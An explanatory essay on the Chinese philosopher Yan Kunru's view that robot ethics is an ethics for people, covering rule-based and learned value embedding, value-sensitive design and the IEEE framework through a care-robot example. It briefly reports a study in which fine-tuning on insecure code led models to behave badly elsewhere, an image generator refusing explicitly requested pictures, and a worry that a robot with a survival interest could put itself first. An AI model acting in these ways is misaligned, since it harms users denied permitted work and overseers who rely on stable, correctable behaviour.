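# Yan Kunru on the ethical design of AI systems

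## Yan Kunru's starting point: robot ethics is an ethics for people

Yan Kunru (闫坤如, born 1977) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology who writes about technological risk and the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. She comes from Baoding in Hebei province and holds a doctorate in philosophy. Her article bylines list her as a professor at South China University of Technology in Guangzhou, at its Research Center for Philosophy of Science and Technology in 2016 and at its School of Marxism in 2018 and 2019.

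In *Robot Ethics* (2019), subtitled "The Ethics of Machines or Human Beings?", Yan argues that robot ethics is addressed to people, and that those who design, run and live with the machines carry the responsibility. Two earlier articles lead up to it. Yan's *Perception of Engineering Risk and Its Implications to Ethics* (2016) deals with why people judge the same engineering risk differently, and Yan and Ma's *Ethical Problem of Artificial Intelligence and Its Protocol Path* (2018) deals with rules for the makers and users of intelligent machines. This account of her views draws on the Chinese and English abstracts of the three articles because none of the full texts was available.

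Yan's article appeared in July 2019, two years after China's State Council published a national AI development plan. A wave of Chinese work on AI ethics followed the plan, and Hou Naizhen of Hokkaido University surveyed it in Japanese in Hou (侯, 2022), *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*. Hou notes that the plan uses the word "ethics" some fifteen times and lists laws and ethical norms among its "safeguard measures". A risk report from China's electronics standardisation institute then proposed two principles. The first is that AI research must serve basic human interests, and the second stresses where responsibility lies when people design AI. In June 2019, a national expert committee issued governance principles for "responsible" AI. When Yan's article came out the next month, Chinese philosophers were arguing over whether an AI system could be a subject in its own right.

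### The argument of the 2019 article

Yan begins with a dispute among scholars over whether "robot ethics" means an ethics of machines or an ethics of human beings. She then takes up a view, which she credits to foreign scholars, that robot ethics and machine ethics are connected fields that study different things. Robot ethics concerns how people design, handle and treat robots, while machine ethics concerns how machines behave towards people and how that behaviour can meet ethical standards.

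Versions of this split are common outside China. Okamoto Shinpei (岡本, 2013), then a doctoral student at Hiroshima University, wrote in *ロボット開発をめぐる二つの倫理学* ("two ethics of robot development") that some philosophers were examining what autonomous weapons or sex robots would do to human society, while others were asking how an artefact could become a moral agent. Okamoto called both "robot ethics", which shows how loose the vocabulary was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* similarly distinguishes AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, from AI systems as subjects, where it places machine ethics.

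Yan then goes beyond sorting the fields by topic and separates them by their responsible party (责任主体), which is the machine in machine ethics and people in robot ethics. This answers the question in her subtitle, at least for robot ethics, which is an ethics of human beings. In the last sentence of the abstract, she is no longer reporting what foreign scholars think and describes robot ethics in her own voice as an ethics with people as the responsible party.

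Yan's argument relies on the notion of a moral agent, which she lists among her keywords. A moral agent is a being, such as a healthy adult, that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. A falling rock can do damage, but it is not a moral agent. Hou points out that Chinese authors translate "moral agent" either as 道德行为者, roughly "one who acts morally", or as 道德主体, "moral subject". Yan uses the second. Calling a robot a moral subject in Chinese sounds close to granting it an inner life, which may be one reason why the Chinese debate about moral agency turns so quickly to arguments about consciousness and free will.

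Yan ends by listing three things robot ethics needs if robots are to develop ethically: an analysis of the ethical stance people take towards robots, an analysis of the approaches research in robot ethics can take, and institutional safeguards. Other authors help add detail to these.

Much else depends on this stance. In *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, the philosopher Steve Torrance says we can see robots as tools, like cars, or as agents and embryonic persons. Robot ethics is only about our own responsibilities if robots are tools, but looks very different if they are agents. The best-known approaches are top-down, in which designers write chosen principles into a machine, and bottom-up, in which the machine picks up norms from cases or experience. On institutions, Yan and Ma had called the year before for rules on the conduct of designers and users, a professional ethics for people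 who work in AI, and better law, all of which bind people.

### A care robot injures a patient

Suppose a nursing home uses a robot to move an elderly patient from her bed to a chair each morning. One day she says no and pulls away. The robot continues the transfer, and her wrist breaks.

Machine ethics deals with the robot's conduct, including whether her refusal should have stopped it and how much her wish should have counted against the medical benefit of getting her up. Ho Tsung-Hsing, a philosopher at National Chung Cheng University in Taiwan, takes this approach in Ho (2020), *反思機器人的道德擬人主義*. Ho argues against "moral anthropomorphism", the idea that whatever moral rules apply to people apply equally to robots. The paper's test case is paternalism, which means overriding someone's wishes for her own good. Ho builds on P. F. Strawson's work on the attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude,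 that people take towards one another within a relationship. A robot lacks personhood and cannot take part in such a relationship, so Ho concludes that it should face stricter limits on paternalistic acts than a person would. On that view, the robot should have let go at once, even if a good nurse might have coaxed her a little longer.

Robot ethics in Yan's sense examines the conduct of the people behind the robot. Someone decided that the robot should complete a transfer once it had begun, and someone tested it, perhaps on healthy volunteers. A manager may have left the ward unstaffed because the robot was there. Duan Weiwen, one of the Chinese philosophers in Hou's survey, usefully separates responsibility for controlling an artificial agent from responsibility for designing it. The nursing home would be responsible for the control and the manufacturer for the design, and either can be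 at fault without the other.

Yan's definition also covers how people treat robots, which an accident inquiry would normally ignore. David Gunkel, a philosopher who writes on the moral standing of machines, complained in *The Rights of Machines* that work on healthcare robots concentrates on controlling the machine's decisions for the sake of human rights, and largely leaves out how people should respond to the robots that look after them. Dai Yibin, another author in Hou's survey, goes some way towards Gunkel's position. Dai argued in 2020 that a robot cannot be a moral agent, since it has no mental states, but that it might become a moral patient, something to which others owe consideration. One of Dai's examples is a robot that has mastered language and nurses the old. This is compatible with Yan's division, because if the nursing staff did owe the robot something, the duty would still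 be theirs.

### Whether the two fields separate

An engineer wrote the robot's rule about completing transfers, or chose the training that produced it. That work falls under machine ethics because it settled how a machine should behave towards a patient. It also falls under robot ethics because the engineer was a person designing a robot.

The literature shows the same overlap. Yan puts design first among the activities that robot ethics covers, while Wang Zijun and Chen Duowen of Northeastern University, in *From "Accord with Ethical Design" to "Start from Ethical Design"* (2025), treat the ethical design of AI as a core topic of machine ethics. Neither classification is wrong. The distinction between robot ethics and machine ethics does not cleanly divide their subject matter, and design, where Yan's approach has most to offer, falls under both.

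A division by responsibility works better, though "responsible party" can mean either the party whose conduct is being judged or the party who has to answer for that conduct by explaining it, paying for the damage and taking the blame. In the first sense, Yan's distinction is clear enough. Machine ethics covers what the robot did at the bedside, and robot ethics covers what the engineers and managers did before and around it. In the second sense, machine ethics would need a machine that can answer for its own conduct, and it is doubtful that one exists.

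The article *How ethical is your ethical robot*, on the robotics site Robohub, argues against regarding robots as full ethical agents. A full ethical agent has to make moral judgements and be able to account for them afterwards, and the only known examples are adult humans of sound mind. The article describes a simple robot with harm-minimising rules in its code. The robot models the consequences of each possible next action and uses the rules to pick one, so it reasons about ethics in a limited sense. But it has to follow the rules, and it cannot justify its choice later. Part of this argument is out of date. Current language models will produce a fluent justification for almost anything they do, so the ability to give an account no longer separates people from machines. But even when a machine can explain its decision, a patient's family cannot claim damages from it, and no one yet knows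 how to make it bear blame.

*Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject*, a Chinese article, reaches the same conclusion from Marx's philosophy of practice. It argues that human beings are moral agents because they remake the world and themselves through labour. AI, on this argument, is an instrument made from human knowledge, limited by its algorithms and data, with no purposes of its own. A reader who rejects Marx will not accept this premise but can still accept the article's practical warning that treating the machine as the moral subject hides the people and social powers behind it. In the nursing home, for example, the manufacturer would benefit from a finding that the robot made a bad decision.

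Some scholars, including some within robot ethics, disagree with Yan. Yang Tongjin, who comes to the subject from environmental ethics, argues in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* (杨, 2020) that moral progress has always meant widening the circle of concern, from family to nation to humanity and then to animals and nature. In Yang's view, robot ethics continues this expansion and extends moral agency itself to social robots with moral functions. A field that does this is no longer an ethics of human beings alone, so Yang and Yan disagree about what robot ethics is. Luo Ao and Li Tao of Beijing Normal University, in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as moving from tool to collaborator to "quasi-subject", since it already shapes how people perceive and act, and they want an ethics of responsibility that is no longer centred on humans. Yet they recommend value-sensitive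 design (building the values of those affected into a technology), attention to ethics through the whole process, and governance by many parties. Only people can carry out these measures, so Luo and Li's disagreement with Yan is much narrower in practice than in theory.

*On the Ethical Responsibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from the philosophy department of Shanghai University, takes a middle position. It finds serious difficulties both in treating intelligent machines as humanity's slaves and in granting them moral agency. It proposes an "extended agent", made up of people and machines together, so that every party connected with the machine bears responsibility. This is attractive where dozens of firms and thousands of engineers have worked on one product. But if the robot bears some of the responsibility, someone has to explain how it could discharge its share, which again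 raises the problem of treating a machine as a moral agent. Yan avoids this because her division gives the robot no share in robot ethics. However, she needs to find a responsible person even where a learning machine has done something nobody could foresee, a difficulty philosophers call the responsibility gap. Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, discuss that gap for robots that move among people, and they too refuse to equate an AI system's capacity to act with moral personhood.

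Yan's division still separates judging the robot's behaviour from judging the people involved. If the nursing-home robot followed its rule perfectly, the fault lies with whoever wrote the rule. But the rule may have been sound, and the robot may have misread the patient's movement as a stumble. In either case, after judging the robot's behaviour, we still have to examine what the people did.

### Ethically aligned design

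Ethically aligned design (合乎伦理设计) means designing an AI system to behave in accord with human ethical norms. The English phrase is also the title of a framework from the IEEE, an international association of engineers. Yan also uses 合乎伦理 ("in accord with ethics") when she names the goal of robot ethics. The Chinese abstract refers to the ethical *development* of robots, while the English one refers to their *design*.

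The idea follows fairly directly from her starting point. If people are responsible for what robots do, they need a chance to influence it. No one else may be in the room when a robot lifts a patient, so people have to exercise much of their responsibility earlier, when they design the robot. And if the robot itself is not responsible, people can demand that its conduct fit the norms, but it makes little sense to demand good motives of it.

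The Chinese word 合乎, "in accord with", suits this modest demand. It recalls Kant's distinction between acting in accord with duty and acting from duty. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business does only the first. Wang and Chen base their criticism on the same contrast. They argue that design that merely accords with morality embeds human principles in the machine, so the resulting morality still belongs to humans. They would add design that "starts from" morality, which embeds a moral foundation from which the AI system could generate its own morality, and they expect the two kinds of design to work together to prevent immoral behaviour. The criticism loses much of its force for someone who begins where Yan does, since she would expect a machine to carry a human morality. Makers would also find it harder to answer for a machine with its own morality. Wang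 and Chen do have a point about coverage, because some situations fall outside written norms, and a machine without a moral foundation has nothing else to guide it there.

A different worry is what the behaviour should accord with. Much of the discussion now goes under the name "value alignment", and *"Value Alignment" or "Reason Alignment"?* disputes the belief behind it, that an AI system with the right human values will make choices that meet human standards of right action. The article argues that values alone leave little room for duties, and that a designer would do better to start from the reasons that make an action right. The care robot, for example, could value the patient's health and comfort, weigh them sensibly, and still break her wrist because it didn't count her "no" as a reason to stop.

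## Top-down and bottom-up ways of putting values into a machine

The usual terms for the ways of getting human norms into a robot come from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*, not from Yan. As AIhub explains, Wallach and Allen distinguish top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. Wang Liang notes in *情境适应性人工智能道德决策何以可能* ("how AI can make moral decisions that adapt to the situation") that a top-down designer has to pick an ethical theory in advance, while a bottom-up system can learn norms without one.

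The choice between the two approaches affects how well people can answer for what the machine does. A patient's family can ask an engineer why she wrote a particular rule. If she only supplied ten thousand examples, she may not know what rule the machine learned from them.

### Writing the rules first

A top-down designer starts with a principle, such as respect for a patient's wishes, and turns it into a rule the machine can check. The nursing-home robot, for example, might stop whenever the patient says "no" or pushes back with more than a certain force. Like the rule-following robot described on Robohub, it would predict the result of each possible movement and reject any that break the rule. If something goes wrong, an inspector can read the rule and compare it with the robot's log.

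Rules cause problems when they conflict. In the 2017 paper "Confucian Robotic Ethics", which Hou summarises, the philosopher JeeLoo Liu tested four sets of rules on the trolley problem. In the standard version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push someone off a bridge into its path.

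Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. In the standard dilemma, where someone is harmed whether or not the robot acts, either choice breaks the law, so the robot may freeze. Liu's Kantian robot has to choose in a way that could serve as a universal law for other robots. This rule gives no clear answer in the same dilemma, so the robot may again do nothing. A utilitarian robot can always decide, because it picks whatever brings the most benefit or prevents the most harm. But a self-driving car built this way would sometimes sacrifice its own passengers, and Liu expects that people might approve of such cars and still not buy them. The robot would also lack the reluctance that makes a person hesitate before sacrificing someone.

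Liu prefers rules drawn from three virtues in the *Analects*. Loyalty comes first and requires the robot to perform its assigned role. Reciprocity requires it to avoid whatever people would most dislike when it has other options. Humanity requires it to help people become better, as long as this breaks neither of the other rules, and to refuse to help with wrongdoing. A robot driving the trolley would therefore divert it, because that is part of its job, while a robot standing nearby would leave the switch alone. No robot would push anyone off the bridge. Many people would accept these verdicts, and ranking the rules avoids the deadlock that stops Asimov's robot.

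Fang Xudong objected to this ranking in 2020, arguing that a robot which puts its role first may become indifferent to everything outside it. The Confucian classic *Mencius* describes a child about to fall into a well and holds that anyone who saw the child would want to help. Under Liu's rules, a robot employed to sweep the yard would have no clear duty to help the child. Wu Tongli, also writing in 2020, questioned whether one system of rules can cover every moral situation and whether following it strictly will keep a robot out of moral danger. In Wu's reading, the Confucian virtues depend on the particular people and community involved, and Liu reduced them to a list of duties and prohibitions.

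Wu's objection applies to a care robot's ordinary work as well as to trolley problems. "Respect the patient's wishes" does not settle whether a flinch counts as a refusal, or whether this morning's "no" outweighs yesterday's request to be up before breakfast. Someone has to decide, and each decision adds a rule with its own exceptions. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, cite Google's Gemini image generator, which at one time refused to produce pictures of white people even when users explicitly asked for them. Sun and Wang blame the simplification that comes with coding values directly.

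### Learning from examples

A bottom-up designer collects cases. People judge each one, for instance by marking whether a robot should have stopped, and training adjusts the machine until its answers match theirs. It then handles a new case much as people judged similar ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists casuistry, the old practice of reasoning from one case to the next, as a bottom-up approach. Developers of large language models use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

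This approach suits the case of the flinching patient. Experienced nurses often recognise a refusal without being able to write down how, and enough recordings of their work might teach a robot to recognise one too. Wang Liang connects the approach to virtue ethics, in which people become good by imitating good people and by gaining practical wisdom from experience. Wang thinks both kinds of learning fit existing machine-learning methods well and would make a machine more sensitive to circumstances than duty-based or utilitarian algorithms could.

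But the machine also learns the flaws in its examples. Feng Yonggang and Zang Yanyan (2024), in *人工智能时代的道德迷思与解蔽* ("moral confusions in the age of AI and how to clear them up"), point out that online data contain the prejudices of the people who posted them. They also say that COMPAS, software American courts use to estimate an offender's risk of reoffending, involves serious racial discrimination. If the nurses in the recordings tended to override confused patients, the robot would learn to do so too, without anyone having decided that it should.

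Even carefully chosen examples only record what people think. *Taking Principles Seriously* contrasts a system built on formal principles with one trained on lay people's perceptions of fairness in matters such as self-driving cars and racial discrimination. At best, the trained system will reproduce common opinion, which can be mistaken about what is fair.

It is also hard to tell what a trained machine has learned. A neural network stores what it has learned in a vast number of numerical settings, none of which states a rule such as "stop when she resists". Developers have to infer the norm from behaviour, and good behaviour in tests can mislead them. Sun and Wang open with a finding from *Emergent Misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues published in February 2025. The researchers took language models that seemed well aligned and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on writing insecure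 computer code. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. Sun and Wang conclude that alignment is far more fragile than people had expected.

The result counts against the idea that a model's values are separate, so that developers can change one without affecting the others. If a care robot's controller works at all similarly, an update that teaches it to lift patients faster might also change how it responds when a patient refuses, so the manufacturer would have to retest all of its behavior.

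### Fixed duties and learned weights

In a hybrid approach, people choose the principles and use particular cases to settle how the machine should apply them. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built an early system of this kind to remind patients to take their medicine. It scores each possible action against several duties and learns from cases how to weigh those duties.

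In a simplified version with invented numbers, a patient refuses a medicine, and the robot can either call a nurse or leave her alone. The designers pick three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting her refusal. They score calling the nurse on each duty from −2 (a serious breach) to +2, and reverse the signs for leaving her alone.

If a patient refuses a vitamin pill, calling the nurse scores 0 for preventing harm, +1 for doing good and −1 for respecting her refusal. With equal weights, these add up to zero and give no decision. If she refuses a heart drug, the scores are +2, +2 and −1. An ethicist judges that the robot should accept her refusal of the vitamin but call the nurse about the heart drug, and the machine searches for weights that produce both answers. One solution gives respect for her refusal twice the weight of doing good, and gives preventing harm any positive weight.

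That leftover freedom matters when she refuses a blood-pressure tablet. In the table, a positive total means that the robot calls the nurse.

| Medicine refused | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting refusal | Total if harm has weight 2 | Total if harm has weight ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin pill | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Heart drug | +2 | +2 | −1 | +4 | +1 |
| Blood-pressure tablet | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −½ |

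Both sets of weights fit the ethicist's two verdicts but give different results for the tablet, so the machine needs another judged case to choose between them. Anyone can check the arithmetic, which helps a manufacturer that has to explain what its robot did. Still, people made most of the moral decisions before any learning began. They chose these three duties, leaving out privacy, for example, and decided how much harm a missed tablet does. If a more cautious designer had given the tablet +2 for preventing harm, the total with weight ½ would have been zero, leaving the robot without a decision.

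Feng and Zang propose a looser mixture. Designers would embed widely accepted moral principles, and the machine would add to them through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. It would also learn from written and filmed accounts of how people react, and it would refuse immoral orders. But people often act against their own principles, so the machine would need a way to decide whether to follow their principles or their behavior when the two conflict. Hammerschmidt (2025), in *Navigating the Nexus of ethical standards and moral values*, also treats the approaches as complements, with developers and policymakers setting standards from above and a virtue-based approach working from below.

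OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, currently combines the two approaches. It sets some firm boundaries and relies on the model's judgment where instructions don't cover a case. Since that judgment comes from training, the fragility that Betley and colleagues found is a problem here too.

### Whether encoding values can work at all

Xia Yonghong (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the usual methods all run into the problem of common sense, which he takes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Some of these methods store human values in the machine, as explicit rules or as patterns learned from labelled data, and others shape its behaviour through feedback. But nobody has written down most of what people know about treating one another, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift. A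 carer learns how to adjust her grip to a patient's small signals by doing it, and Xia cannot see how anyone would teach this to an AI system that has no body.

Even a machine with the knowledge would have to work out which parts of it mattered at a given moment. Xia illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same cart, so the robot pulls out both and the bomb explodes. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while the robot is considering whether moving the cart will change the colour of the room. A third robot can sort relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but there are so many that it also runs out of time.

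This part of the argument has dated. Current language models can spot the bomb on the cart without working through the colour of the walls, and they have learned a great deal of common sense from text that never states it as a rule. The carer's grip remains a harder test. Xia's distinction between two ways a machine can fail people holds up better than his examples. A machine may misunderstand what people want, or it may understand and pursue something else. Progress in common sense helps with the first problem but does little about the second.

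Xia's remedy is to give AI a vulnerable body. He draws on Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, who trace all value to the precariousness of living things. An organism has to keep itself alive, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A machine built on this model would know what was relevant because it would have needs, and it would develop its own values. Xia accepts that those values might be hostile to humans and endanger their survival.

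Xia therefore wants to replace value alignment with what he calls value symbiosis, in which people and machines benefit from each other's existence and recognise each other's values. Designers would keep the two from competing, for instance by making machines prefer deserts to sunny meadows, and would leave people in control of something the machines need, such as electricity. This is hard to reconcile with his view that designers could no longer implant values in such a machine, since he asks them to give it empathy and a taste for deserts, which amounts to choosing some of its values. It is also unclear why a nursing home would want a robot with an interest in its own survival, since the robot could then have reason to put itself before the patient.

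*"Value Alignment" or "Reason Alignment"?* argues for starting from reasons because the reasons for and against an act explain whether it is right, and rightness in turn explains value. In the medication example, the patient's refusal counted as a −1 that a large enough benefit could outweigh. A designer working with reasons could instead treat the refusal as, for example, a reason to set some options aside before comparing benefits. That is closer to how a good nurse thinks about consent, although someone still has to tell the machine which facts count as reasons and how strong those reasons are.

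A 2026 reply, *An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment*, classes both value symbiosis and reason alignment as bottom-up and argues that neither can replace top-down design. It proposes a "meta-value norm", a norm for how to hold and revise all other norms. Its test is whether a way for people and machines to live together could apply universally. By that standard, every particular goal is incomplete and open to revision, but any revision needs the fullest possible reasons.

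The reply is right that learning does not remove the need for top-down choices, since a developer who lets a machine learn everything still selects the examples. But the proposed norm is too abstract to help a robot decide whether to let go of someone's wrist. It would work better as a rule requiring the manufacturer to justify every change to the robot's conduct, which would also fit well with Yan's view that responsibility lies with people.

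### A morality of the machine's own

Wang and Chen go further and call for a machine morality that is not merely human. They argue that embedding human norms raises difficulties about what the machine's morality is, how anyone can know it and what it is worth. Their proposal depends on whether a machine could be a moral agent, which has long been disputed in China. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, reviewed 262 Chinese articles from the decade to 2020 and found that threats to human agency, a category that includes this question, were the third most discussed issue, after privacy and equality.

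Several Chinese authors would reject the idea that AI can have a morality of its own. Liu Yongan, in Hou's survey, argues that AI lacks conscious experience and therefore the empathy and first-person reflection that a moral agent needs. Xie Jing (2024), in *Whether the machine subject moral consciousness can be generated*, has a similar doubt, arguing that the sense of beauty leads people towards moral consciousness and that no one can simulate this sense. *Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* adds the worry that people's own capacity for moral judgment may weaken if they hand moral decisions over to machines.

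These arguments do not refute Wang and Chen's point about situations that written norms do not cover. Learning from cases already attempts to prepare a machine for such situations, without assuming that the machine is a moral agent. But a "moral foundation" learned this way is one that people chose and trained into the machine, and it still produces only conduct that accords with morality. Wang and Chen's stronger claim, that the resulting morality would belong to the AI, requires the AI to be a moral agent, which it is not if Liu Yongan and Xie are right.

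The stronger claim would also be hard to test. When a patient pulls away and the robot lets go, an inspector sees the same movement whether the robot has a morality of its own or follows a rule. The inspector could tell the difference only if the robot's morality departed from human morality, for example if it judged the patient's refusal mistaken and held on. Wang and Chen want to keep the external norms alongside the machine's inner morality, so someone has to decide which prevails when they conflict. A manufacturer that is responsible for injuries to patients will probably give priority to the external norms.

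## How designers find the right values, and what they answer for

A manufacturer that gives priority to external norms still has to find out which norms matter to the people its robot will handle. Yan's 2016 article on engineering risk helps explain why this is hard. Yan argues that a risk is objectively real but also partly constructed by the people who perceive it. Their perception depends on features of the risk, such as how familiar, catastrophic, predictable and controllable it is, and on their own knowledge, attitudes and ways of thinking. It also changes over time.

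In the nursing home, an engineer who has watched the robot complete ten thousand transfers may see a broken wrist as a rare fault. The same risk looks much larger to the patient, because she cannot stop the machine once it has hold of her. She knows less than the engineer about how often the robot fails, but more about what it is like to be lifted against her will.

Yan wants to remove or reduce such differences through engineers' sense of responsibility, better communication about risk, and ethical decision-making in social stability assessment, a Chinese procedure for judging whether a project will provoke unrest. For a designer, though, some of the disagreement is worth keeping. If the engineer merely persuades the patient that the robot is safe, he may never learn that she objects to being held.

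In their 2018 article, Yan and Ma are more concerned with what happens when things go wrong, and warn that AI may create conflicts over responsibility and spread risks more widely through society. The rules, professional ethics and laws they call for give people duties, but don't tell a designer which values to build in. Yan later took up value-sensitive design, a method for choosing those values. Zhang, Zhou and Zheng (2025), in *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, cite a 2021 article of hers as a discussion of how the method applies to AI.

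### Value-sensitive design

Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington developed value-sensitive design in the 1990s. It has three parts, which designers can carry out in any order and repeat. In the conceptual investigation, designers work out which values are at stake, what they mean and where they may conflict. In the empirical investigation, they study what matters to the people concerned, including people who are affected by the product but never use it. In the technical investigation, they examine how existing technology helps or hinders those values and what a new design could do better.

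For the care robot, the conceptual work would include deciding what counts as a refusal from a patient with dementia. The empirical work would mean talking to patients, night nurses and visiting relatives. Engineers would then test whether the robot can let go quickly without dropping anyone. If it can't, "stop when she refuses" might have to mean lowering the patient back onto the bed, and the designers would have to go back and ask the patients whether that is acceptable.

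Friedman's group offers designers a list of thirteen values to start from, including privacy, autonomy, informed consent and calmness. Critics of fixed lists would rather draw the values from the people concerned. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) point out that a list can miss what matters in a particular place, while interviewers can overlook a whole group, and people may fail to mention something important. What people value may also lack ethical weight. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore combine the two methods, starting from four values that a European Union expert group named for AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

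Machine learning makes the method harder to apply. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to select declarations for extra scrutiny. The designers want it to be free of bias, so they leave out ethnicity. They then have to leave out postcodes too, since a postcode can reveal ethnicity. Even then, the network may pick up an unintended bias in training. Umbrello and van de Poel say that learning can "disembody" a value the designers built in.

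A designer who knows that fairness matters still has to turn it into something measurable. Wang (2025), in *From Engineering Ethics to Ethical Engineering*, calls this the translation problem and gives the example of AI Fairness 360, a free IBM toolkit with dozens of fairness measures. One of them, demographic parity, requires the system to flag the same share of each group. Another, equalised odds, requires the rate of correct detection and the rate of false alarms each to be equal across groups.

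Suppose two districts each send in 1,000 tax declarations, with 100 fraudulent ones in the first and 50 in the second. A perfect detector flags exactly those 150. It satisfies equalised odds, because it catches every fraud and flags no honest person in either district. It fails demographic parity, because it flags 10% of one district and 5% of the other. To equalise the shares, the office would have to investigate honest people in the second district or ignore fraud in the first. The toolkit can calculate both measures, but someone still has to decide which one is the right test of fairness here.

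Umbrello and van de Poel propose four phases, which designers repeat as needed: studying the context, identifying values, turning them into requirements, and building and testing prototypes. Their example is Corona Datenspende ("corona data donation"), an app that Germany's public health institute announced in April 2020. Users volunteered data such as heart rate, sleep and postcode from their phones and smartwatches, and the institute used the data to map possible infections.

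The context was a pandemic in which governments wanted to protect health and reopen the economy. The app was meant to promote health while respecting the four values on the European list. Studying the context raised further concerns. An employer or a bus company might require the app, which would make it voluntary in name only, and people might switch off their phones to keep their freedom of movement. In the Netherlands, sixty scientists and other experts warned their government that tracing apps could stigmatise people or give them a false sense of security.

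A designer derives requirements by working down from a value to a norm and then to technical features. For example, the value of preventing harm leads to a norm of protecting privacy, which leads to features such as pseudonyms, storage on the user's own phone and automatic deletion. But designers can't tell from these features whether people who have the app will stop keeping their distance from one another. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore recommend testing the product in small trials that grow in stages, as in drug testing, and monitoring it throughout its life.

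The example illustrates the method but does not test it, because Umbrello and van de Poel applied the method to an app that already existed, and the institute had gone straight to release. They also treat the app as a contact-tracing app, but the data they describe do not record who met whom, so some of the dangers they list apply only to other apps. The case for monitoring behaviour after release is still strong, and it is stronger for a care robot that keeps learning on the ward.

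### What a survey can add

Chinese work on value-sensitive design has mostly been theoretical, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to add quantitative data. In 2023 they collected 1,052 valid responses to an online questionnaire that asked people to rate nine values connected with AI. The average ratings all fell between 3.48 and 3.79 out of 5.

The researchers then fitted a "multiple indicators, multiple causes" model, which treats a person's sensitivity to AI's values as something no one can observe directly. In simplified form, the model has two parts:

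*S* = γ₁*x*₁ + γ₂*x*₂ + … + γ₉*x*₉ + error

*y*ⱼ = λⱼ*S* + error, for *j* = 1, 2, 3

*S* is the hidden sensitivity, and each *x* is a person's rating of one value. The three *y*s are answers about how widespread, important and lasting the person thinks AI's value issues are. Each γ measures how strongly one rating predicts sensitivity when the other ratings stay fixed, and each λ links sensitivity to an answer.

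Transparency had the largest standardised coefficient, followed by algorithmic fairness, job security, clear responsibility, human agency, emotional balance and the choice of values. Information security and ecological protection had no statistically significant effect. Respondents aged 17 or under and those aged 56 or over were more sensitive than those in between, and sensitivity rose with education. Neither gender nor working in AI made a significant difference.

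Zhang and colleagues conclude that information security and ecology have not yet attracted wide public concern, but the model does not support this. A coefficient shows how well a rating predicts overall sensitivity, not how much people care about the value. If every respondent gave information security the top mark, the rating would predict nothing, because it would not vary. Zhang and colleagues themselves attribute older respondents' high scores partly to strong concern about information security. The ranking should not lead a manufacturer to spend less on protecting patients' records.

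The results also may not hold for the Chinese public at large, because the researchers used convenience sampling and snowball sampling, in which respondents recruit others. Such a survey is unlikely to include frail patients who do not go online, though they are the people the care robot lifts. Even a perfect sample would record only common opinion, which could not settle how much transparency is worth when it conflicts with another patient's privacy.

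### When values collide

*Value-Sensitive Design for Autonomous Driving*, a Chinese article from 2026, argues that when designers embed values without ranking them, the values conflict in extreme traffic situations and the car's software may have no way to choose. The article proposes a "lexical order", in which a higher principle always takes priority over a lower one. The software compares its options on the first principle and uses the second only to break a tie, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second.

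Like Liu's ranking of the Confucian rules, a strict order prevents deadlock whenever the options differ on some principle. But it can give absurd results when the first principle concerns a quantity such as risk, since two options rarely carry exactly the same risk. If safety comes first and privacy second, and a camera inside the car would cut the chance of a crash by one in a billion, the car must film its passengers all the time. A designer can avoid this by ignoring very small differences in risk, but someone then has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore, because the order doesn't settle that.

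Value-sensitive design need not treat all values as equally important either. Umbrello and van de Poel treat the values a design must respect as constraints, and the values it promotes as goals to pursue as far as the constraints allow. Their scheme doesn't settle what to do when two constraints conflict, for example when respecting a patient's refusal would let her fall. Ranking the values would help most in such cases.

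Li Dashan distinguishes first-order from higher-order moral algorithms and argues that automated driving does not need the higher-order kind. Engineers have good reason to put most of their effort into braking early and avoiding emergencies. But when a car cannot avoid an emergency, its makers will still have to defend whatever it does.

### The IEEE framework

The IEEE framework addresses the same problems for a whole profession. The IEEE published a first version in December 2016, a second in December 2017 and a full edition in 2019. The second version has five general principles: respect for human rights, priority for well-being measures, accountability of designers and operators, transparency, and awareness of misuse. The 2019 edition adds effectiveness, the competence of operators, and people's control over their own data.

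The framework has three steps for embedding norms. Designers identify the norms of the community where the system will work, build them into the system, and evaluate whether it follows them. Because of the first step, a system in a Guangzhou nursing home may follow different norms from one in Oslo. The last step is difficult. *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (van de Poel, 2020) examines how to verify that a system respects the values that the IEEE and the European Union have named.

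The framework drew plenty of criticism. Downes, who writes about education and technology, applauded its intentions but said it read like "Ethics by Engineers". He objected in particular to its prioritizing metrics of well-being, because a metric is not the outcome it is supposed to measure. For instance, a nursing home could raise its satisfaction score by using the robot only on patients who never complain.

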